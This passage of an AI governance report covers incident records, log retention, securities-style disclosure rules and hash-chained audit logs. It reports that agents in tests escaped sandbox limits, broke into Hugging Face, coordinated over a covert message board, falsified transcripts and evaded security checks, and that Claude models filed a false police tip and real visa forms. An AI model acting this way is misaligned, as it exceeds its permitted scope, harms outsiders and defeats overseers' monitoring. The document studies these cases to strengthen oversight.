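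For four days after the announcement, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were the intruders. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions. One way would be for agents to attach an identifier to their requests, so that a victim could ask the right company on the first day. This would help less against agents that hide their identity, so developers would still need to log outgoing traffic themselves.

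The cleanup that followed shows why evidence must be preserved early. Within hours, responders had disabled 311 of the server's repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines. Stopping such an attack is urgent, but wiping a machine destroys any evidence that hasn't been copied. A response plan should name the person who will copy the evidence, because the people fighting the attack will be busy.

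### Warnings that didn't stop the work

OpenAI's technical report begins its account on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in a training run tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on a shared server asking for a file, and other agents began to reply. In August OpenAI could still describe both agents' reasoning, so it must have kept at least some training logs for about three months.

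| Date | What staff or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages a month later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found agents in an ExploitGym test using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
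| 5 July | The server had failed under heavy agent activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and restricted agents' access; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the attack the next day |

Responders at OpenAI identified the message board on 27 June. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or of how much it mattered in early July. The people who needed this information did not have it when the company resumed testing.

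An incident record could have preserved that knowledge. If the responders had opened one under the server's name on 27 June, anyone investigating the same server on 5 July would probably have found it and read that agents were cooperating there. That would have made a takeover of the server look much less like an isolated break-in. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would then have delayed the tests, which resumed the day before the new message board appeared.

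The technical report describes what the responders saw and advised on 27 June, but not why they thought the test could safely continue. They may have had a good reason, such as believing that the server couldn't reach the internet. If they had written that down, a colleague who knew about the unauthorised internet access in May could have corrected them.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. But the warnings will seem more obvious to a reader who knows the outcome than they were at the time. The table omits the false alarms from those weeks, and outsiders don't know how many there were. A company that stopped work for each one might never finish a test. Records of false alarms would also let responders check how often a particular kind of alert had been serious.

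### The October 2026 federal practices

Three months after the attack, the US government published advice on incidents like it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

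The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. It belongs to the "respond" stage, but a developer that began collecting only then would have no record of the events that caused the alert. Some of the other practices would also improve the records. Companies should set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses in advance, which makes it harder to play down an event because stopping would be inconvenient. They should also give outsiders a way to report incidents, so that a victim like Hugging Face knows whom to contact.

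Under the practices, a "control incident" occurs when agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. On that definition, the unauthorised internet access in May was probably already an incident, six weeks before the attack. When the NSA (2026) announced the practices, it described such incidents more narrowly, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the announcement might not have counted the May access as an incident.

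The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions in material the agent read, because the agent was then following instructions, though not its operator's. This distinction helps researchers study agents that misbehave on their own initiative. In the example of the deleted database, however, nobody would know at first whether instructions on a web page had caused the deletion. Developers should use the same form for both kinds of event and fill in the cause later.

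Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that the guidance also recommends involving executives more personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks. OpenAI's leaders couldn't have known those risks on 7 July. Executives can't read thousands of transcripts, so they depend on others to write the risks down.

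The practices are voluntary, and no regulator will check whether a company follows them. They could still influence the courts. A lawyer suing a developer that had kept no evidence could ask why it ignored advice from three federal agencies.

### Near misses and a list of data to preserve

The failed attempt on 8 May seems to count as a near miss under the federal practices. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim go further and count events that could have caused harm as incidents.

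A single near miss often looks trivial. An agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file harms nobody, and the note can even look funny. The pattern is more worrying, because within two months agents were sending tens of thousands of messages. A company can see such a pattern only if it has recorded the early cases in a form it can count.

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It points out that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, the companies involved and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require incident reports. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI company's agents broke into another company, didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. A rule that made developers keep evidence only of reportable incidents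 would therefore not cover attacks like that one.

A duty to report near misses could discourage companies from recording them, just as compulsory publication can discourage testing. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. A simpler safeguard would be to require developers to record every near miss, report only the serious ones, and let inspectors read the rest.

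The more practical objection to recording each flag separately is the number of entries. Suppose a developer has a million agent runs a day and its monitors flag one in a thousand. If each entry took ten minutes, staff would spend about 167 hours a day writing them, which is full-time work for 21 people, and they would soon start copying and pasting. It would be better to write one entry for each type of behaviour, with a running count and links to the transcripts, and to review the behaviour again when the count rises sharply.

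GovAI also recommends that policymakers specify which data developers must preserve. Without a list, a company can decide after an incident that an inconvenient log wasn't relevant, and an inspector has no standard for challenging that decision. A detailed list would soon go out of date, since agents may communicate next year in ways that nobody logs now. Legislators could avoid this by specifying what logs must show, such as what the agent read and whose authority it used, and leaving the file formats to a technical standard that experts update every year.

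### What it costs to keep transcripts

OpenAI redacted the lengths of its transcripts, so any estimate of the cost of storing them has to assume a length. At 10 million tokens each, a transcript would take up about 40 megabytes, and all 1,300 would take up 52 gigabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing them all would cost about $1 a month, or about $10 if they were ten times as long.

Reading the transcripts cost far more than storing them would. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, though some of that went on studying the messages. Keeping one 40-megabyte transcript for ten years would cost about ten cents. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One reason to keep the original transcripts is that better software may later find something the agents missed.

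A company's total bill depends on how many agents it runs. The figures below assume a million runs a day at a million tokens each, or 4 terabytes a day. They also show how far back the surviving transcripts would have reached under each policy if OpenAI had suspended deletion on 27 June, when the monitoring tool raised its alert, or on 20 July, when staff connected the attack to their own agents.

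| How long the company keeps everything | Storage cost per year | Oldest transcript if deletion stopped on 27 June | Oldest transcript if deletion stopped on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $29,000 | 28 May | 20 June |
| 90 days | $86,000 | 29 March | 21 April |
| 1 year | $350,000 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| 10 years | $3.5 million | June 2016 | July 2016 |

With 30-day retention, even suspending deletion on 27 June would have been two days too late to save the transcripts of 26 May. With 90-day retention, suspending deletion on either date would have saved every transcript from the first failed attempt onwards. But 90 days would have been too short for the Claude Opus 4.6 incident, which Anthropic discovered about seven months later.

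Backups and a searchable index would add to these costs. Even if they made storage five times as expensive, keeping a year of transcripts would cost less than $2 million, a small sum for a company that spends $100 million or more on training.

Developers can't reasonably save the whole system state for every run. If a copy of each agent's working environment took up 20 gigabytes, 30 days of copies from a million runs a day would fill 600,000 terabytes and cost $12 million a month to store. Developers can instead log the versions and settings, which take up almost no space, and save full copies only when something looks wrong.

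### Short retention, extended after an alert

A common compromise is to delete logs quickly by default and keep them longer after an alert. Storage would cost only about $46,000 a year if the developer in the table kept everything for 30 days and 1% of its transcripts for five years.

Evidence survives only if something raises an alert before the company deletes the log. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because there is so much data, Johnson reported. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. If a monitor misses an event and the company deletes the log 30 days later, nobody can check it again with a better monitor. Anthropic couldn't have found the Claude Opus 4.6 incident if it had kept only the transcripts its software flagged.

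Keeping every transcript creates security risks as well as storage costs. Transcripts contain the model's raw reasoning, which is valuable to competitors, and OpenAI allowed the METR report to quote only thirty raw excerpts of it. They can also contain passwords. OpenAI's agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board, and anyone who stole the archive could have used those credentials until Hugging Face replaced them. Developers should encrypt old transcripts and limit who can search them, as they should with old checkpoints.

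There is a strong case for keeping transcripts from a developer's own training runs, tests and internal agents for a long time by default. They contain few customers' secrets, and they cover the most capable models when staff understand them least. A year seems a sensible minimum, rising to at least five years after an alert, which is how long the EU Code already requires signatories to keep incident documentation.

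The extension should start automatically. On 27 June the people on call decided that the test could continue, and if they had also had to decide whether to preserve its logs, they might well have seen no need. An alert should suspend deletion at once, and only a written decision by someone outside the team running the test should lift the suspension. The suspension should also cover every run that used the same shared system. The message board began in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym, so preserving only the ExploitGym logs would have left out the records of how it began.

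Developers should keep logs of customers' agents for a shorter time by default, mainly to protect privacy. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default for companies that build on its models is 30 days, except under zero-data-retention terms. In the invented case, the customer whose monitoring was switched off might take six weeks to notice. By then the developer would have deleted its copy of the log, and it could find out what the agent had done only if the customer had kept one.

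## Securities disclosure and the reporting of safety news

A developer with complete logs still has to decide which incidents to disclose. Publicly traded companies face a similar decision whenever an event could move their share price. Securities law governs what they must announce and when, but it exists to protect investors, who may care little about a danger to other people.

### Three ways to make companies announce news

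Australia has the broadest rule. Under Listing Rule 3.1 of the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), a company must immediately announce any information that a reasonable person would expect to have a material effect on the price or value of its shares. The company counts as aware of information once a director or senior manager knows it, or ought reasonably to have learned it in the course of their work, so executives can't postpone an announcement by avoiding bad news. A company may stay silent only if the information is confidential, a reasonable person wouldn't expect its release, and it falls into one of five categories, including trade secrets, unfinished negotiations and matters too indefinite to announce.

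Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to have a significant effect on the share price. Since 5 June 2026, companies no longer have to announce the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, such as each round of merger talks. They must keep those steps confidential and announce the final event.

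The United States relies mainly on a list of events that companies must disclose. When one occurs, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive, the company must file a Form 8-K with the SEC, generally within four business days. In 2023 the SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the list, as Item 1.05. The filing must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact on the company (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The four business days run from when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but there is no fixed deadline for doing so.

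Important news that isn't on the American list can often wait for the company's next periodic report. The two main American exchanges tell companies to release important news promptly, but they rarely punish companies that don't, and investors generally can't sue over a breach of exchange rules.

| | Australia | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must announce | Anything likely to have a material effect on the share price | Inside information, except intermediate steps | Events on a list |
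| When the clock starts | When a director or senior manager knows, or ought to know | When the inside information exists | For cyber incidents, when the company decides the incident is material |
| Deadline | Immediately | As soon as possible | Usually four business days |
| Grounds for waiting | Confidential information in one of five categories | Three conditions, with a written record | For cyber incidents, a risk to national security or public safety, if the US attorney general agrees |

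A list of reportable events is easier to enforce, because it is usually clear whether an event on it, such as a chief executive's departure, has happened. But a list misses whatever its drafters didn't foresee. The SEC wrote Item 1.05 with outside hackers in mind, and it covers unauthorised events that endanger a company's own systems or data. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A listed developer in that position would have had to consider whether the damage was material. If its agents had harmed only Hugging Face's systems, Item 1.05 would probably not have applied to the developer.

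### How likely and how large

American courts call a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. This test is hard to apply to an event that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer called Basic had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. The Supreme Court held that materiality depends on balancing the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company, and rejected the argument that merger talks become material only once the parties have agreed on a price and structure.

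Multiplying the two is a crude but useful way to do this. Suppose the developer in the invented case, whose model switched off its monitoring in 4 of 200 runs, is listed and worth $100 billion. If the fault appears in customers' systems, the developer will have to withdraw the model, at a cost of $20 billion. The manager blames the wording of the test and puts the probability of the fault appearing there at 2%, while the engineer puts it at 30%.

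| Who estimates | Probability | Expected loss | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 2% | $0.4 billion | 0.4% |
| The engineer | 30% | $6 billion | 6% |

The law sets no percentage threshold for materiality. Accountants often use 5% as a first test for errors in financial statements, but SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on it alone. Still, a court would be much more likely to call the result material on the engineer's estimate than on the manager's. An outsider could not check which estimate the company used, or whether it was reasonable, unless someone had written the estimate down.

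An American company wouldn't necessarily have to announce even a material result, because Form 8-K has no item for safety tests and, as the Supreme Court noted in *Basic*, silence is not misleading without a duty to disclose. An Australian company would have to announce a material result at once unless it could show, for instance, that the finding was still too indefinite. A European company might argue that an unfinished evaluation is only an intermediate step towards a release, but nobody knows yet whether a regulator would agree.

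Europe's highest court also treats probability differently. In a 2012 case about the resignation of Daimler's chief executive, it held that a future event can be inside information only if there is a realistic prospect that it will occur, however much it would move the share price. Under that rule, a remote chance of catastrophe wouldn't qualify. The result of the safety test might qualify, since the test has already happened, if the result by itself were likely to move the share price.

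The calculation changes when other people bear the harm. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that the fault will hide an attack on a hospital that kills 50 patients and costs the developer $1 billion in compensation. The expected cost to the company is $1 million, or 0.001% of its value, which no investor would notice. The expected number of deaths is 0.05, which a safety regulator would want to know, especially if the fault were cheap to fix.

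Materiality also becomes a weaker test as companies grow. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. California's AI law treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, and $1 billion is about 0.06% of that value. The largest developers could therefore cause serious harm without changing their value enough to matter to shareholders.

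### Permission to wait, with a written reason

A European company can delay announcing inside information only if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. Since June 2026, the information also must not contrast with the company's latest public communication on the same subject. A developer that had just told customers its model never interferes with monitoring couldn't use this exception to delay announcing a test result showing that it does.

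The company must also keep a record of the delay. An EU implementing regulation of 2016 lists the contents, which include:

- the date and time when the inside information first existed, when the company decided to delay, and when it expects to publish;
- who made the decision, and who is checking that the conditions still hold;
- evidence that the company met the conditions at the start, and any later change.

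When the company publishes the information, it must tell the regulator that it delayed. Depending on the country, it either sends a written explanation at the same time or provides one only if the regulator asks. The company must have the record in both cases, so a regulator that asks later doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory.

This would suit AI incidents well. A developer often has a good reason to delay a report, such as an unfixed flaw that attackers could use. It could do so if, on the day it decided to wait, it recorded what it knew, who made the decision and when they would reconsider. When the report arrived, an official could compare the developer's reasons for waiting with what happened later.

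The European rule has a gap that legislators should close before copying it. A company has to record a delay only if it accepts that it has inside information. If a manager decides that the news isn't important enough to count, the company doesn't have to record that decision, which is the one an inspector would most want to examine. The American stockbrokers' rule on data breaches avoids this gap. An AI rule could do the same by requiring a record of every decision not to report an event that an employee had flagged as possibly reportable.

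### Late, vague and unnecessary filings

Securities regulators have punished some very late disclosures. In December 2014, Russian hackers stole data on hundreds of millions of Yahoo accounts, and Yahoo's security team learned of the theft within days. The company told investors almost two years later, when it was selling its main business to Verizon. It paid the SEC $35 million in 2018. According to the SEC, senior managers and lawyers had received internal reports of the breach but never properly considered whether to tell investors.

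Amir, Levi and Livne's *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for the withheld ones. The natural explanation is that companies hide the worst attacks, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment. The study couldn't include attacks that nobody revealed, and it predates Item 1.05.

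Other companies disclose on time but say little. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies over their disclosures about hacks carried out through SolarWinds software. Unisys, which paid $4 million, had described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical although it knew that hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data. Two of the five SEC commissioners dissented, arguing that the omitted details were immaterial and predicting that companies would now fill their filings with trivial events to avoid being second-guessed.

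Some companies had already begun to file too much. In January 2024 Microsoft used Item 1.05 to report a break-in that it said had not had a material impact on its operations. Others did the same, and in May an SEC official asked companies to use the form's general item for incidents they hadn't found to be material. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 cyber incident disclosures from the rule's first year and found that fewer than 10% described a material impact. Investors who receive many such notices may stop reading them.

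This evidence suggests where AI reporting will fail, though it doesn't show how companies would behave without the rules. If a deadline depends on a company judging that an event is important, the company can delay that judgement. Fear of punishment encourages other companies to report everything in uninformative language. Requiring specific facts helps with this second problem, because it is harder for a company to give a general statement about risk when it has to list the systems an agent entered.

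### A murder tip in a spam folder

Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 show why it matters when a reporting deadline starts to run. On 18 July, a Claude model under test submitted a false tip about a homicide through the Philadelphia police website. The tip went to a spam folder, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026). Anthropic detected it in late September, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

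Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when the mistake was discovered.

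Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. The account also describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and models that got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

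The three dates that matter in each case are those of the event, its detection, and the notice to someone outside. The table adds the four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Public on 9 September |
| Access in three other tests | From April | 24 July | Public on 30 July |
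| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | Police on 7 October, public on 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Euronews' *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say* (2026). Most of the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's notice to the police passed before the company knew about the tip. Even if staff found it as early as 21 September, they told the police within 16 days.

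If a deadline of four business days from detection had applied, Anthropic would have missed it by at least one day. Its notice would have been due on 6 October if it found the tip on 30 September, the latest date consistent with "late September". The company would easily have met California's deadline of 15 days from discovery, had that applied. Neither deadline would have shortened the nine or ten weeks before anyone there noticed, so a developer could comply fully and still tell the victim months after the event.

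A regulator could make the disclosure period start earlier by borrowing the Australian test of what a company ought to have known. A careful developer might be expected to find within days that an agent had submitted a form to a police website, if its logs clearly showed this. Members of Congress have put a similar question to Anthropic about its hacking incidents. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked whether anyone had seen unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reviewing them. They added that the company had not answered the first question when lawmakers asked it in August.

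Frequent checks look feasible for at least some events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's two-stage search of 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, fewer than 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A developer could search new transcripts this way every week. But the search has limits. On 9 September Anthropic reported that it had found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins, and it detected the police tip only later that month. The search may not have covered the tip, or Claude may have considered it too minor.

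The notice should go first to whoever can limit the harm. Detectives who had read the tip could have wasted days on it or suspected an innocent person, so the police needed to know before the public, and certainly before any investor. The public can usually wait for a fuller account. After Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. That process will need a definition of when "immediately" begins.

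### Why California received no report

The dispute over the Hugging Face attack is about whether it had to be reported to the state at all. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

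KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two more specific reasons: the attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason is convincing for most of the definition. The second is weaker, because the exclusion belongs to the clause on deceptive models and covers only tests designed to provoke deception, while OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Its agents falsified parts of their transcripts and evaded automated security checks, so a regulator could argue that the clause on deceptive models applied. The regulator would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

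Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because that bill would have required a report within 72 hours when, for example, a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not yet occurred. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. After the attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

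The attack may also not have met Europe's reporting threshold, but because of the model's release status. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and The Next Web points out that OpenAI never released the internal model mainly responsible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe, it might have had to report Sol's part in the attack but not the internal model's larger part.

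SB 53's purpose, as the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others explains, is to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A high threshold protects officials from having to handle many minor reports, but the law produces no such evidence if companies report nothing. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If no reports arrive, the state can't easily tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies are ignoring the law.

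The threshold hasn't protected OpenAI from legal action. In November California's attorney general sued the company over the attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If an event is serious enough for the state to sue over, the state should probably be entitled to hear about it. A list of events like the one on Form 8-K would achieve this without any estimate of catastrophic risk. It could include any unauthorised entry by a developer's agents into another organisation's systems, whether or not it happened during a test and whatever the damage.

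Reporting to the state would not by itself inform the public. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, and lawmakers may receive them with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on the incidents reported to it.

### What Anthropic now owes its shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so it now has legal duties it didn't have when its models filed the visa applications. It must publish audited accounts, describe its main risks and significant lawsuits, and explain each year how it manages cybersecurity threats. It must also file a Form 8-K when certain specified events occur, including a material breach of its own systems.

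None of this would have forced the company to announce the October cases. A false tip and 20 unprocessed forms cost it almost nothing, and no 8-K item covers them. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming test behaviour publicly unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule. Break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests damaged other organisations' systems. If one of those organisations were listed, it might have to tell investors about the intrusion even though Anthropic did not have to.

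Listing has more effect on what Anthropic says voluntarily. A company that speaks about safety must not mislead investors, and the SEC enforced this against Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing issued a press release defending the aircraft's safety, although its own review had found that a flight-control system posed an ongoing safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC set up a fund for investors who had lost money, so passengers' families had to seek compensation elsewhere.

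Anthropic knows that its models have gained unauthorised access, so under the same principle its filings can't describe such access as only a possibility if the difference would matter to investors. The duty could also make the company more cautious in its voluntary reports, because shareholders' lawyers will now read them for errors. Legislators who want those reports to continue shouldn't rely on the company's goodwill alone.

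Securities law contains something close to a recording duty. Listed companies must maintain "disclosure controls", procedures to ensure that staff record the information investors are owed and pass it to the executives who decide what to publish. In 2021 the insurer First American paid the SEC almost $500,000 because its controls had failed. The executives who issued a public statement about a flaw that exposed customers' documents didn't know that the company's security staff had found it months earlier and left it unfixed.

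OpenAI's leaders were similarly uninformed in early July, when the company resumed its hacking tests. A disclosure-controls rule for safety would require developers to maintain a way for on-call engineers' reports to reach the people who can stop a test. Securities law now requires Anthropic to maintain such a channel for news that matters to its share price, but not for news that matters only to people other than investors.

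## Proving that a record has not been changed

A developer that keeps an incident to itself may have to hand its records to an investigator a year later, and the investigator will want to know whether anyone has rewritten them. The developer can prepare for this easily by giving an outsider a short fingerprint of the records, which reveals nothing about their contents. A matching fingerprint shows that the records haven't changed since the outsider received it, but not that the developer recorded events honestly or completely.

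### Fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

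A developer can therefore commit itself to a document while keeping it secret. For example, on the day of a release decision, it sends a regulator the hash of the manager's written reason. A year later, it hands over the text, and the regulator hashes it. If the two hashes match, the text has not changed since the day of the decision.

The developer should add a long random number to a short record before hashing it, and keep the number with the record. Otherwise, if an entry says only "approved" or "rejected", anyone who has the hash can compute the hash of each word and see which one matches.

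### Three entries in a chain

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) traces such logs back at least to work published in 1999 by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. The chain below covers the invented case of the model that switched off its monitor, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

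| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model disabled its monitor in 4 of 200 runs | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | Instructions reworded; 0 of 200 runs | 3f9a | 81c4 |
| 3 | Manager approves release and blames the first wording | 81c4 | d27b |

Suppose someone later changes the 4 in entry 1 to a 0. The entry's hash becomes b60e, but entry 2 still contains 3f9a, so anyone who checks the chain will find the break. The forger can put b60e into entry 2, but that changes entry 2's hash, which then doesn't match the one in entry 3. If the forger corrects entry 3 as well, the chain has no breaks, but its final hash is no longer d27b. Someone checking the log can then detect the change only if an outsider holds d27b to compare with the new final hash.

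Deleting entries from the end of the record is easier. If the forger deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for genetic designs in which the checker gets the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source to detect such deletions.

The outsider's copy also has to be recent. If the last hash the regulator received was 81c4, the developer can still drop or rewrite the manager's approval. A developer that sends a hash at midnight each day can change that day's entries until then, so a law that requires same-day records should also set a deadline for sending the hash.

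### Who holds the latest hash

One option is a timestamp authority, which signs a hash of the record together with the time and never sees the record itself. This prevents backdating. But a developer could timestamp two versions of a test plan and later produce whichever suited its results.

A transparency log makes it harder for a developer to record hashes of two plans and later disclose only one plan. The log is a list that only grows, and outsiders can check that the operator hasn't removed anything. An auditor who saw two hashes from the developer in the log could ask for both plans. The best-known transparency log, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that identify websites.

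*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several places to put a hash by whom each one requires people to trust. The table adds write-once storage, which American brokers may use for their records, and a full copy held by a third party.

| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by the developer | Nobody made a careless or partial change | The developer |
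| Timestamp authority | The record existed by a certain time | The authority |
| Transparency log | The same, with every submitted hash on view | The log's operator, and outsiders who check it |
| Public blockchain | The same, with no single operator | The network, to stay available and not reverse entries |
| Write-once storage | Nobody overwrote what the developer stored | Whoever runs the storage |
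| Full copy held by a third party | The exact contents, even if the developer destroys its own | The custodian |

A hash can't recover a deleted record, so only a full copy held by an outside custodian protects against a developer that deletes everything. The developer could encrypt the copy and leave the key with a third party, so that the custodian can't read the copy and the developer can't withhold it.

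Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party, which might include a developer and a company its agents had attacked. They concede that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. A developer and its regulator can agree on one in advance, so they rarely need a blockchain.

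### Revealing one transcript out of 400

A developer may want to prove that one transcript is genuine without handing over the rest. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes this possible. With four transcripts, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the software joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and then hashes the two results together:

root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The developer gives the regulator only the root. To prove later that transcript 3 belonged to the set, it hands over that transcript, h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The regulator can then recalculate the root without learning what the other three transcripts contain. With 400 transcripts the proof needs at most nine hashes, because 2⁹ is 512, and they take up 288 bytes.

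Hash trees could improve the random sampling of transcripts under the EU Code. A developer that draws the sample itself could keep redrawing until it got a favorable one. Instead, it could first send the AI Office the root of the tree and the number of transcripts, then let the Office choose which ones to see. A small sample would still usually miss a rare failure, but the developer couldn't make that more likely by swapping transcripts after sending the root.

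### What a tamper-evident log costs

The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* combines a chain, hash trees and a blockchain. For each action by an AI agent, it records details such as the command, its effects, the safety checks and any human approval. After every 100 actions, it builds a hash tree and publishes a hash that commits to the root. The operator holds the details in encrypted form. Each action has its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions needs only three keys.

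Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on simulated logs of up to 10,000 actions. Recording an action took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Sealing each batch took about 30 milliseconds, though some of that work could happen in the background. A smaller test on five real coding-agent sessions showed a similar pattern.

They then tested one edit and one deletion at each of ten positions in a log. The chain alone exposed nine of each, missing those that affected the final entry. Adding hash trees exposed all twenty changes. Only a comparison with the published hashes exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two histories and shows them to different people.

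Cost is a poor excuse for not keeping the log and publishing its hashes. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A tree can hold any number of actions, so a developer could publish one hash a minute however many agents it ran. At the cheaper price, that would cost about $1,200 a year. If the developer ran a million agents a day and each took 100 actions, the log would grow by about 51 gigabytes a day, roughly 1% of the space the transcripts would need.

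The paper lists six limits:

- The recorder misses any action that bypasses it.
- Nobody can trust entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine.
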